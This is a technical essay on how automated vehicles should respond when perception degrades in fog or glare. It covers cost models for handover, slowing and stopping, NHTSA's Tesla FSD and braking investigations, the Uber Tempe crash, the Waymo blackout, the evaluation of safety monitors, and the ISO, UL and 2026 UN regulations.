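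To end the takeover request, the driver must take hold of the steering wheel, and the system checks that they are looking mainly at the road or mirrors, or that their head movements suggest driving. This check can show that the driver is looking, but not that they understand the scene. After the handover, the car must not switch to another system that keeps steering or holding the speed. It may fade out its steering support, and emergency braking stays on.

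In the cost model, a handover has the expected cost

$$T+pH\,\big(e+(1-e)\,d\big)$$

where $T$ is the cost of interrupting the driver, $e$ the share of the harm that occurs before the driver is in control, and $d$ the share of the rest that the driver fails to prevent. In sudden fog, a driver sees little more than the car does. With the illustrative values $T$ = 2, $e$ = 0.4 and $d$ = 0.5, 70% of the harm remains, and slowing is better at every probability. If a camera has slipped out of alignment on a clear day, the driver's view is much better than the car's. With $e$ = 0.1 and $d$ = 0.1, only 19% of the harm remains, and a handover beats both slowing and stopping between 9% and 16%.

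### Late warnings in Tesla's driver-supervised system

The software in a Level 2 system relies on a driver who should already be watching, but its warnings still matter. An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, shows how treating them as minor can fail in poor visibility. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026.

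FSD perceives the road only with cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, reports nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One person died and one was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

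The monitor failed in the same scenes as the perception software, missing hazards where they were more frequent than usual. Its miss rate cannot be estimated from the nine crashes, because NHTSA selected only cases that had gone wrong, which do not show how often FSD drove through glare safely or how often the monitor warned in time.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had distributed the update or which cars had it. It also suspects under-reporting, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes in the same way.

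When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it raised the estimated number of affected vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The trade publication Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more possible incidents. Electrek also reported that such an analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would run until September 2027. The agency would then decide whether to close the case or press for a recall.

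NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of what one would need to judge the response. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla has to state

- how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view
- how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on or switch off
- how long it takes to alert the driver
- how much time passes between the alert and switching off
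- whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before that point.

If recognition takes one second, the alert another second and the driver 2.7 seconds to respond, a car at 100 km/h travels 131 m before the driver responds. Braking at 2 m/s² from the moment of recognition would cut its speed by 27 km/h over the remaining 3.7 seconds. The last item in the list matters because a car that does nothing before it switches off leaves the whole response to the driver.

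NHTSA also asks for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A manufacturer needs the same figures to lower speed according to detection range. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks for the reasons and any safety studies. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none, so removing the chime may well have slowed reactions. A quieter alert may also have reduced annoyance about false alarms, but Tesla's reasons are not public.

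Drivers can only judge a warning if they know what the system can do. The letter quotes a Tesla post stating that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this matches the system's capabilities in testing and on the road. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), published after a crash on 13 October, mentions the analysis but gives no outcome. In that crash, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and nothing so far suggests that poor visibility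 played a part. If the driver's account is right, the car had no alert driver to hand control to.

### The cost of braking for nothing

Tesla has also had the opposite problem. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes an investigation into driver assistance slowing cars for no visible reason, covering 695,000 Teslas from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla received 25,731. Excluding duplicates, the complaints concern about 25,900 vehicles, or 3.7% of the total. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it.

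The agency found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026 because of the "low demonstrated hazard", though it did not rule out a defect. Reports had fallen to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, after software updates in early 2022. Some of the data were consistent with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which also led Tesla to introduce the degradation monitor.

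Thousands of false slowdowns on fast roads led to no known crash, probably because the drivers behind had enough distance and the Tesla drivers quickly corrected the error. This suggests that $c$ can be small in the cost model. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so its false slowdowns may last longer.

Needless braking by robotaxis has led to collisions. NHTSA began investigating Cruise in December 2022 after three crashes in which its cars braked hard and were hit from behind, and Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 cars in August 2024. The agency began investigating Zoox in May 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into the back of its test vehicles, which had braked unexpectedly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for a software update in 2025.

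Much of the rear-end risk from a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a car slows from 80 km/h to 50 km/h because of a false alarm, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 4 m. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 15 m, so a motorcyclist following at 12 m would hit it. The car loses the same speed either way, but gentler braking gives the person behind more time to respond. The Tesla complaints describe a similar range of braking, from 10 mph lost in three seconds (1.5 m/s²) to 20 mph lost in one second (nearly 9 m/s²).

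A manufacturer can cut false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but then the monitor misses more hazards. In its letter on visibility, NHTSA asks Tesla to list all changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, with the number of correct and false detections and any trade-offs. If Tesla made the monitor less sensitive to avoid complaints, its answer might help explain the late alerts, but this is only a possibility so far.

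### Uber's one-second delay

In March 2018, Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her previous path, so it could not work out that she was crossing.

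The software concluded that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid needless hard braking, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, so that it could check the hazard and the human operator could act. By then the software could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had programmed it in that case only to give an alert and slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

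The wavering classification was itself a warning. If a car travels at speed $v$ and has $t$ seconds left before the impact, it needs a deceleration of $v/2t$ to stop in time. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, which gives roughly these values:

| Time before impact | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 5.2 s | 1.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | 3.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 8.2 m/s² |

Gentle braking from 5.2 seconds before the impact would have been enough, even if the software never identified the object. If the object had turned out to be harmless, the car would have lost a few seconds. Uber's software waited when the classification was uncertain, and it had no response between driving on and emergency braking. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because the software presumably had trouble classifying many harmless objects too. Braking gently for each of them would have been a nuisance, but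 the risk of a rear-end collision would have been much lower than with the hard braking that Uber wanted to avoid.

### When many cars are cautious at once

The cost model treats each warning as a separate event, but a single event can affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis became cautious at the same time. Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm their decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests for confirmation came in so quickly that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

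The problem was that the response to the dark lights relied on a limited number of people. Nothing in this account suggests that the cameras failed to see the lights. As a hypothetical example, 20 operators who need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute. If 500 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for help in 10% of cases, 25 requests arrive per minute, and nobody waits long. At 30%, 75 arrive per minute. After ten minutes, 350 requests are waiting, and a new one waits almost nine minutes for an operator.

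A stop that causes little disruption when one car makes it can therefore cause a lot when a whole fleet does, because $S$ rises with the number of cars that stop together. A stopped robotaxi may also block a junction and delay other drivers, and a manufacturer that counts only its own passengers will mostly overlook that delay. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed either effect.

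Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and would adapt them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. This information works like a change in the prior probability in Bayes' rule. A single dark traffic light may mean that the camera has missed something or that the junction is unusual, but during a known power cut dark lights are expected, so they are much weaker evidence of either. Restricting a fleet before fog arrives would likewise reduce the number of cars that request help at once.

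### When a binary response is better

Slowing is a poor choice when the car has lost control or sensing. If the brakes or all the cameras fail, the warning is almost certainly true, and slowing does not restore braking or sight. In the model, $p$ is close to 1 and $k$ may be too. Even if slowing removed 70% of the harm, stopping would be better whenever $p$ was above 13%.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by whether the car's situation is already clear. It is clear when a fault has been detected, whereas fog or a doubtful object leaves several possibilities, so the car benefits from a response that it can still strengthen or withdraw. They also stress that the two approaches can work together, with a planner that prepares for several futures and a separate filter that intervenes when one of them occurs.

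There may also be no safe speed, as on the wet motorway described earlier, where a car slow enough to stop for an obstacle risked being hit from behind. A strict rule to stop whenever no speed is safe would be wrong there, because stopping in the lane would increase the danger from behind. The best course is to leave the motorway at the nearest exit or hard shoulder, if the car's perception is still good enough to get there. If it isn't, slowing with hazard lights on may be the least bad choice for a short time.

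Finally, the car needs a reliable monitor. The model uses a single value for $p$, but a manufacturer may know only that it lies between 1% and 40%, for instance because the input is unlike anything in the test data. The cost of slowing could then be as high as 13, while the cost of stopping never exceeds 5. If the upper value were 10%, the cost of slowing would be at most 4. Zheng and colleagues note that planners rely most on testing and least on formal guarantees when inputs are unfamiliar, so wide ranges are likely for those inputs.

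A monitor that misses hazards raises a different problem because the car gets no warning. Suppose one in 50 dense-fog scenes contains a hazard and the monitor detects only 20% of these hazards, with the same 2% of false alarms. When the monitor gives no warning, the probability of a hazard is still 1.6%, above the 1.4% at which slowing becomes worthwhile. The car should therefore slow in all dense fog, whatever the monitor reports. It needs a separate signal to recognise the fog, such as a free-space check or a weather report. If it has none, the manufacturer can keep the system from switching on where fog is likely.

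## Showing that a graded response is safe

Suppose a manufacturer states that its car is safe in fog because it slows down when perception gets worse. The statement combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The monitor's signal follows the real perception error.
- The response is strong enough for that error.
- The response arrives in time.
- The response does not create a greater danger than the one it removes.

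Engineers test the uncertainty signal on recordings they did not use for training and calculate an upper bound on the miss rate in each condition. If the monitor reports a detection range of 60 m when the true range is 40 m, the car will drive too fast even if the rest of the software works well.

The strength of the response can be wrong even with a perfect monitor. A car that correctly measures a range of 60 m but slows only from 130 km/h to 100 km/h still hits a stationary lorry at 63 km/h. The racing car that set its speed from a network's entropy may have had this weakness, because it kept full speed until the entropy reached 78% of its maximum.

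Timing depends on how quickly the range shrinks. If it shrinks by $q$ metres per second, the stopping formula for speed gives the braking the car needs to keep up:

$$a_{\text{needed}}=\frac{q}{\sqrt{r^2+2R/a}}$$

With a perception range of 60 m, a reaction time of 0.5 s and emergency braking of 5 m/s², a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² can still stop within its range if that range shrinks by about 10 m per second. If it shrinks by 20 m per second, the car must brake at 4.1 m/s², which drivers behind may not expect. If the range shrinks by 10 m per second and the warning lags by one second, the car overestimates its range by 10 m and could hit an obstacle at 36 km/h.

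Tests for new dangers have to include other traffic, including drivers who follow too closely or cut in. They also have to cover false alarms, because the car slows for those too.

A vehicle test without a crash does not establish all four claims, because errors can cancel out. A monitor that overestimates the range by a third does no harm in light fog if the speed table happens to be too cautious there. The same monitor could cause a crash in dense fog, where the table may not have that extra margin.

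### Why detection scores do not settle it

Researchers usually rate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, suppose 100 out of 100,000 scenes contain a hazard. Monitor A scores 80 of the hazards above every harmless scene and the other 20 below every harmless scene. Monitor B scores one fifth of the harmless scenes above every hazard and the rest below. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. The car can use A to react to 80 hazards with no false alarms, but with B it would have to accept 19,980 false alarms to catch any hazard.

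The illustrative losses from the choice between slowing and stopping are 100 for an unhandled hazard, 5 for a stop, and 1 for slowing, which still leaves 30% of a hazard's harm. With these losses, ignoring both monitors gives a total loss of 10,000, stopping at A's warnings gives 2,400, and slowing at B's warnings gives about 23,000. The car would therefore do better without B.

The score has the same limits when used to rate driving behaviour. The European Commission presented such a test to the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision with 0.832. Both are useful indicators, but their scores do not show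 at what distance a car should react or how often it would react unnecessarily.

AUROC also weights all errors equally, so a missed pedestrian 15 m ahead counts as much as a missed car on the far side of a motorway barrier. A warning that arrives too late for the vehicle to brake still counts as a success.

Many tests of out-of-distribution monitors also measure the wrong thing. They check whether a monitor can separate images in one dataset, treated as normal, from images in another, treated as unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead catch the model's wrong outputs, whatever dataset the image came from. In their experiments, very good results at spotting unfamiliar data gave a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors on that task did not identify the best one for catching errors.

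### Measuring the whole system

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that include what the vehicle does after a warning. The tester first defines a safety return $S$, which falls with every harm, and a mission return $M$, which rises with progress. In simplified notation, the measures are

$$\text{safety gain}=\mathbb E[S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}}]$$

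$$\text{residual hazard}=\mathbb E[S_{\text{ideal}}-S_{\text{with}}]$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\mathbb E[M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with}}]$$

The labels "with" and "without" refer to the monitor, and "ideal" refers to a system whose perception makes no dangerous errors. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total danger of driving without a monitor, so the residual hazard includes any danger that the monitor does not remove.

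In an invented example, 10,000 simulated drives each cover 5 km of fog, and some include a stationary lorry on the road. The monitor raises a warning in one in ten drives, and each stop lasts an hour.

| Per 10,000 drives | No response | Stop when warned | Slow when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the lorry, no warning beforehand | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Car hits the lorry after slowing | 0 | 0 | 14 |
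| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| All collisions | 120 | 45 | 50 |
| Collisions with a serious injury | 72 | 24 | 21 |
| Average delay per drive | none | 6 min | 9 s |

If $S$ counts collisions, stopping has a safety gain of 75 and a residual hazard of 45, while slowing has a gain of 70 and a residual hazard of 50. Stopping looks slightly safer by this measure, but it causes 40 times the delay. If $S$ counts serious injuries, slowing has the higher gain, 51 against 48, because the car hits the lorry at a lower speed. Which response is safer therefore depends on $S$, and a manufacturer should choose $S$ before running the test.

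The residual hazard also indicates that the monitor needs improvement. In 30 of the 50 collisions that remain with slowing, the monitor raised no warning, so no change to the speed table could prevent those 30.

The same measures can be applied to the simulated racing car of Yun and Azizan. Both adaptive margins prevented every collision with the unfamiliar obstacles, so each has a safety gain of 18 collisions per 100 runs and no measured residual hazard. If the mission is to reach the goal, the ensemble margin has an availability cost of 30 runs per 100. The SCOD margin has a negative availability cost, because the car reached the goal in 32 more runs per 100 than it did with no margin.

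### A closed-loop test

Closed-loop testing, in which the car's decisions determine what its sensors detect next, is the most direct way to compare a graded response with its alternatives. Most of it has to take place in simulation, because testers cannot produce situations such as a broken-down lorry on a foggy motorway on demand.

The tester chooses scenes that contain a hazard, such as a stationary vehicle or a pedestrian crossing the road, and an equal number of ordinary scenes without one. Without the ordinary scenes, a car that slowed all the time would score very well. Other vehicles follow, overtake and cut in, and they react to the car being tested.

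The next step is to damage the sensor data by a controlled amount. For fog, the simulator mixes each pixel's true colour $J$ with the fog's own brightness $A$, according to the distance $d$ of the object:

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

A fog thickness $\beta$ of 0.05 per metre leaves 5% of the contrast at 60 m, and the tester can make the fog more severe by raising $\beta$ in steps. The tester can also increase the brightness and area of glare, or the strength of sensor noise. Unfamiliar objects have no natural scale of severity, but the tester can vary their size, or how far their shape departs from the objects in the training data, as Yun and Azizan did by replacing circles with squares and stars. If the car also has lidar and radar, the simulator must apply the same fog to them, or the car will rely on a sensor that real fog would have weakened.

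Tests can follow Aher's example for combining image degradations realistically. The training images for the camera monitor have at most two degradations each and exclude impossible pairs, such as heavy rain with heavy snow or extreme glare with severe darkness. A fixed share of the images stays clean. But a test should not use the same image generator as the training data, since the monitor may have learned to recognise the generator's fog instead of real fog.

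Each scene then runs with the same traffic and damage under no response, a binary response and the graded response. A fourth run replaces the monitor's estimate of severity with the true value, which shows how much of the remaining danger comes from the monitor's errors. In a fifth run, the car ignores the monitor and always drives at the graded car's average speed. If this car has as few collisions as the graded one, the benefit came from lower speed rather than from the monitor.

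For each run, the tester records:

- collisions, including those from behind
- the impact speed, since a response that cuts it from 107 km/h to 30 km/h has value even if the collision count stays the same
- false slowing, meaning time spent below the normal speed while the real detection range was long enough for that speed
- progress, as travel time, completed journeys and time spent stuck.

Four kinds of damage, six severity levels and five versions of the car give 120 combinations to test. Running each combination 1,000 times for 30 seconds takes 1,000 hours of simulated driving in total, which is practical on a modest number of computers.

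### Why recorded drives are not enough

Recordings of real drives are the best evidence about the monitor's signal, because the fog and the objects in them are real. However, they cannot show that the response is safe, because a car that responded to the signal would have recorded different images.

Suppose a recording shows a car driving through fog at 130 km/h with a lorry ahead. If the car had instead braked at 2 m/s², it would have reached 80 km/h after about seven seconds, 48 m behind its recorded position. Every later image shows the lorry from a place the braking car would not yet have reached. Vehicles behind would also have reacted to the braking, but the recording does not include those reactions.

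The response can change the score that triggered it. With an exposure time of 10 ms, a car travels 36 cm while the camera takes one image at 130 km/h and 22 cm at 80 km/h, so slowing reduces the blur of nearby objects. The monitor's score improves, the car accelerates, the blur returns and the car slows again. Spray from a lorry ahead causes a similar cycle, in which the car drops back, the score improves and the car closes the gap again. The images in a replayed recording don't change when the car slows, so a replay would show one steady warning where the real car would swing between two speeds. Separate thresholds for engaging and releasing the response can stop the swinging, but only a closed-loop test shows whether they are far enough apart.

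Some simulators now rebuild recorded streets so that a virtual car can leave the original path. This helps engineers test changes in the car's position and timing. But the simulations still rely on assumptions about how fog scatters headlights at distances not covered in the original drive, and engineers have to check those assumptions against measurements on a test track.

### How far the recent studies go

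The 2025 and 2026 experiments each contain part of such a test. Yun and Azizan used closed-loop simulation but did not compare their results with a binary response. Grabowsky and colleagues tested an ideal monitor, but the driver that received its signal finished fewer routes than the driver without one, so better information alone did not produce a better response. Manchingal and colleagues used a real car but did not measure whether it became safer.

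Aher's monitor has the most systematic grading of severity, and its warnings still came before the detector failed when the alarm threshold was 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8. No vehicle drove in response to these warnings. The result supports the claim about the signal for one detector, but it does not yet support the claim about timing, because the lead is measured in severity instead of seconds.

Methods for unfamiliar scenes rely heavily on experiments, so Zheng and colleagues call for standard benchmarks. Until those exist, a method's collision rate in one simulator is weak evidence of how it would rank in another.

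### How many trials

If $N$ independent trials pass without a failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. This approximates the earlier bound for tests without a miss, $1-\delta^{1/n}$, with $n = N$ and $\delta = 0.05$. To show that a response fails in at most one encounter in 100,000, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000.

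A graded response needs more evidence than a single threshold does. If it has five speed levels, each should meet the limit on its own, which takes 1.5 million encounters in total. For 95% confidence that all five bounds hold together, each bound needs 99% confidence, which raises the total to 2.3 million.

Showing that a graded response is safer than a binary one takes less driving than showing that collisions are rare, but it still takes a lot. If a binary response leads to a collision in one drive in 1,000 and a graded one in one in 2,000, a test needs about 47,000 independent drives with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on identical scenes reduces this number, because differences between scenes then add less random variation.

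Consecutive images from a camera do not count as separate trials, because errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. At ten images a second, a car collects 300,000 of them in just over eight hours. When each drive supplies $m$ images and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in images from the same drive, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

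If a test set has 300 drives with 1,000 images each, and images from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, the 300,000 images are equivalent to about 600 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate is then one in 200, rather than the one in 100,000 that 300,000 independent images would give. It is safest to count each whole encounter as one sample. Sinha and colleagues similarly calibrated their aircraft monitor with one value from each run.

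Simulated runs have a similar weakness. A manufacturer can easily produce 300,000 runs by rearranging the traffic on 30 road layouts, but the bound then applies only to those layouts and to the simulator's version of fog.

Testing bad conditions separately saves many trials. Suppose 0.9% of all drives pass through light fog and 0.1% through dense fog. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 3,000 in light fog takes 9,000 drives without a failure, and showing one in 300 in dense fog takes 900. Weighted by how often each type of fog occurs, these limits add up to at most one failure in about 160,000 drives overall. The saving depends on the assumed frequency of fog. A commuter in a valley with ten times as much fog faces ten times the risk from it, which the fleet average does not show.

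### What the standards ask for

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. A graded response can borrow two of its ideas. The first is the fault tolerant time interval, the time between when a fault occurs and when it could lead to a dangerous event if nothing intervened. The car has to detect the fault and react within this interval. The timing claim for a graded response has the same form, with fog in place of the fault. The second is the "warning and degradation strategy", which specifies how the car alerts the driver and what reduced functions it continues to offer. The standard also requires that at ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, at least 99% of the relevant hardware failure rate be harmless or covered by safety mechanisms. No such target applies to a working camera in fog, since nothing has failed.

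ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards caused by fog. Under this standard, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances such as low sun that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. They must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Possible measures in the standard include better sensors, restrictions on the function and a handover to the driver, so a speed limit that follows the detection range counts as a restriction. After release, the manufacturer must keep watching for new triggering conditions in the field.

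Neither standard focuses on neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, choose and check its data against those requirements, build an assurance argument and plan measures for the time after release. All this applies to a learned monitor as much as to the perception network it checks. As a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 8800 may still change before it becomes a full standard.

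UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics the case has to address, including degraded operation and departure from the ODD, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also asks for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For a car that slows in fog, one indicator could compare the distance at which the software first detects each object with the range the monitor was reporting at that moment. If more than 1% of objects are first detected closer than the reported range, the claim that the reported range is reliable is in doubt. The count has to exclude objects that come out from behind a van, and it omits objects the car never detects.

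ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It replaced a 2020 technical report that grew out of an industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019). The white paper already specified that a vehicle should be able to recognise when it no longer achieves its nominal performance and continue in a degraded mode within reduced limits, which is close to a graded response. Like the other standards, ISO/TS 5083 leaves the manufacturer to decide how much slower the car should drive.

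### Can a learned monitor count as a safety mechanism?

In ISO 26262, a safety mechanism is a technical solution that detects faults or controls failures to keep the system safe. If a manufacturer can count a monitor as a safety mechanism, it may accept a weaker perception system, because the monitor compensates for part of the weakness. Counting a learned monitor as a safety mechanism is contentious.

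Engineers justify conventional safety software by tracing each requirement to the code and its tests. Critics of a neural monitor can object that it has no line of code for "recognise fog", and that it may fail together with the software it supervises. NHTSA's findings on Tesla suggest this happened when glare and dust impaired the cameras and the degradation monitor gave no timely alert. Supporters can answer that people cannot fully specify perception either, and that a measured miss rate is better evidence than a code review. An uncertainty wrapper is easier to defend than a neural monitor, because engineers can read its decision tree and check the evidence behind each leaf.

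How much credit a monitor deserves depends on the probability that it misses a dangerous perception error. If perception fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of these failures, a failure goes unnoticed in one encounter in 10,000. Encounters in which perception works correctly provide no evidence about the monitor's miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 10%, a manufacturer needs 29 independent perception failures, all caught by the monitor. To show a miss rate of at most 1%, it needs 299, which would take about 300,000 encounters on the road at the same failure rate.

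Engineers can produce many failures by injecting them in simulation, but the resulting risk estimate applies only to the kinds of failure they thought of. A tenfold reduction in risk is therefore plausible for known conditions such as fog or a blocked lens, provided that the test covers failures that could affect both the camera and the monitor. None of the published studies provides the evidence needed to claim a hundredfold reduction for unfamiliar objects.

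A manufacturer can also design the car so that its safety case depends less on the monitor. The monitor can lower the speed but never raise it above a limit set by a simpler check, such as one based on the free space that lidar has confirmed. If the free-space check permits 80 km/h and the monitor sets a limit of 64 km/h, the car drives at 64 km/h. If the monitor fails silently, the car drives at 80 km/h, which the free-space check still supports. The safety case then relies on the monitor only for objects the check would miss. The manufacturer should also cap the braking that the monitor can trigger, for example at 2 m/s², so that a false alarm does not cause a rear-end collision.

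### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two versions with the same technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The two regulations differ in legal status. Governments can object to Regulation No. 185 until the end of January 2027, and it takes effect immediately afterwards if too few do, according to the United Nations notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* conflicts with this notice, as it said the regulation was expected to take effect about a month after the vote. The vote established the global regulation immediately, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it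 into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot do so must tell the forum why.

Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on topics including the safety case and validation. China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes this unsafe.

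The UN text contains no speed table like the one for lane-keeping systems in Regulation No. 157. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer may therefore choose any speed in fog that it can justify, but it has to include the four claims in its safety case because no official test would establish them.

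The UN rules distinguish two types of automated driving feature. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, ADSF-1 features need a user who can take over, while ADSF-2 features do not. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, the system must check that the user is ready. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition as collisions, faults, remote termination, exits from the operational design domain and failed handovers.

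None of these lists includes fog that the ODD allows at reduced speed, so a car that slows for it would remain in normal operation, while the same fog outside the ODD would lead to a fallback. The border of the ODD therefore matters a great deal, but the British paper raises open questions about defining the condition, assessing its risk, switching off the feature afterwards, and deciding what a car without a fallback user should record once it has left its ODD.

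In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council also proposed changes to the handover. When too little time remains for a person to take over, the car would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition instead of starting a handover. During a handover, it would reduce its steering and braking gradually, and it could take back control if the vehicle became unsafe. The forum has not adopted these proposals.

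Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Their simulation tools must be credible, and authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. A manufacturer that relies on simulated fog would have to show how closely the simulation matches measurements. Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. An authority may give little scrutiny to a response it does not know how to assess. Japan has asked the working group to consider whether end-to-end driving models need their own rules, because their decisions are hard to trace.

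The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed change to the official guidance would let manufacturers choose how to apply this comparison, without favouring any approach, as long as they explain their choice. The choice could considerably change how fast the car drives in fog. A careful driver who sees 60 m, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time from 65 km/h. An automated car with the same range that reacts in half a second can stop in time from 80 km/h. The manufacturer could therefore choose 65 km/h by matching the careful driver's speed, or 80 km/h by matching the driver's ability to stop in time. Using the recorded speeds of ordinary drivers could justify an even higher speed, because many people drive too fast in fog.

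The guidance on the ADS regulations is not legally binding. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that places explanations and examples beside the text of the regulation. It covers normal, critical and failure situations, the ODD and the credibility of simulation. A revised version went to the November 2026 session of the UN forum for discussion, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. Regulation No. 185 could therefore take effect about two months before its guidance is final.

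**Reporting after release.** Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and investigate and report safety-relevant events, and the vehicles must store data about the automated driving. Reportable events include a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the vehicle needs one. According to SAE comments listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the rule does not cover near-collisions on the way to a successful stop. It would also cover few failures of a graded response, because a car that slows too little in fog and gets through by luck never tries to reach that condition. The manufacturer would have to look for such cases itself, for example by checking after each foggy drive how often the car was travelling too fast for its actual sensing range.
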